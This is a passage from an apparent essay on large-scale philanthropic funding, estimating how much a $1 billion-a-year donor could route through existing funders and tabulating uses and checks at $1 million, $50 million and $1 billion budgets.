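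Manifund's funders other than Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation expect to give about $600 million in 2026. If none of them can more than double its giving in a year, they could absorb at most $600 million from a donor with $1 billion a year, and probably less, since several of those forecasts are uncertain. The donor would have to give the remaining $400 million or more through Coefficient, spend it on something new, or wait to give it. Lewars thinks anyone planning to give over $100 million should at least consider starting a new organization. The new funder would itself control about a third of the field's money, so its founders should plan from the start to divide its decisions among people who can rarely overrule each other.

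| Yearly budget | Main use | Second use | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | First grants to new groups, directly or through a regrantor | Outside money for a group that caps its main donor's share | Would another funder have paid anyway? |
| $50 million | Just over half the budget of several mid-sized organizations, promised for three years | A reserve for sound groups that lose their main donor | Do the new grantmakers ever disagree with Coefficient's about real proposals? |
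| $1 billion | Growth of several existing mid-sized funders | A new foundation with separately run budgets, and some university posts | Does the money depend on the same AI shares as other donors' wealth? |
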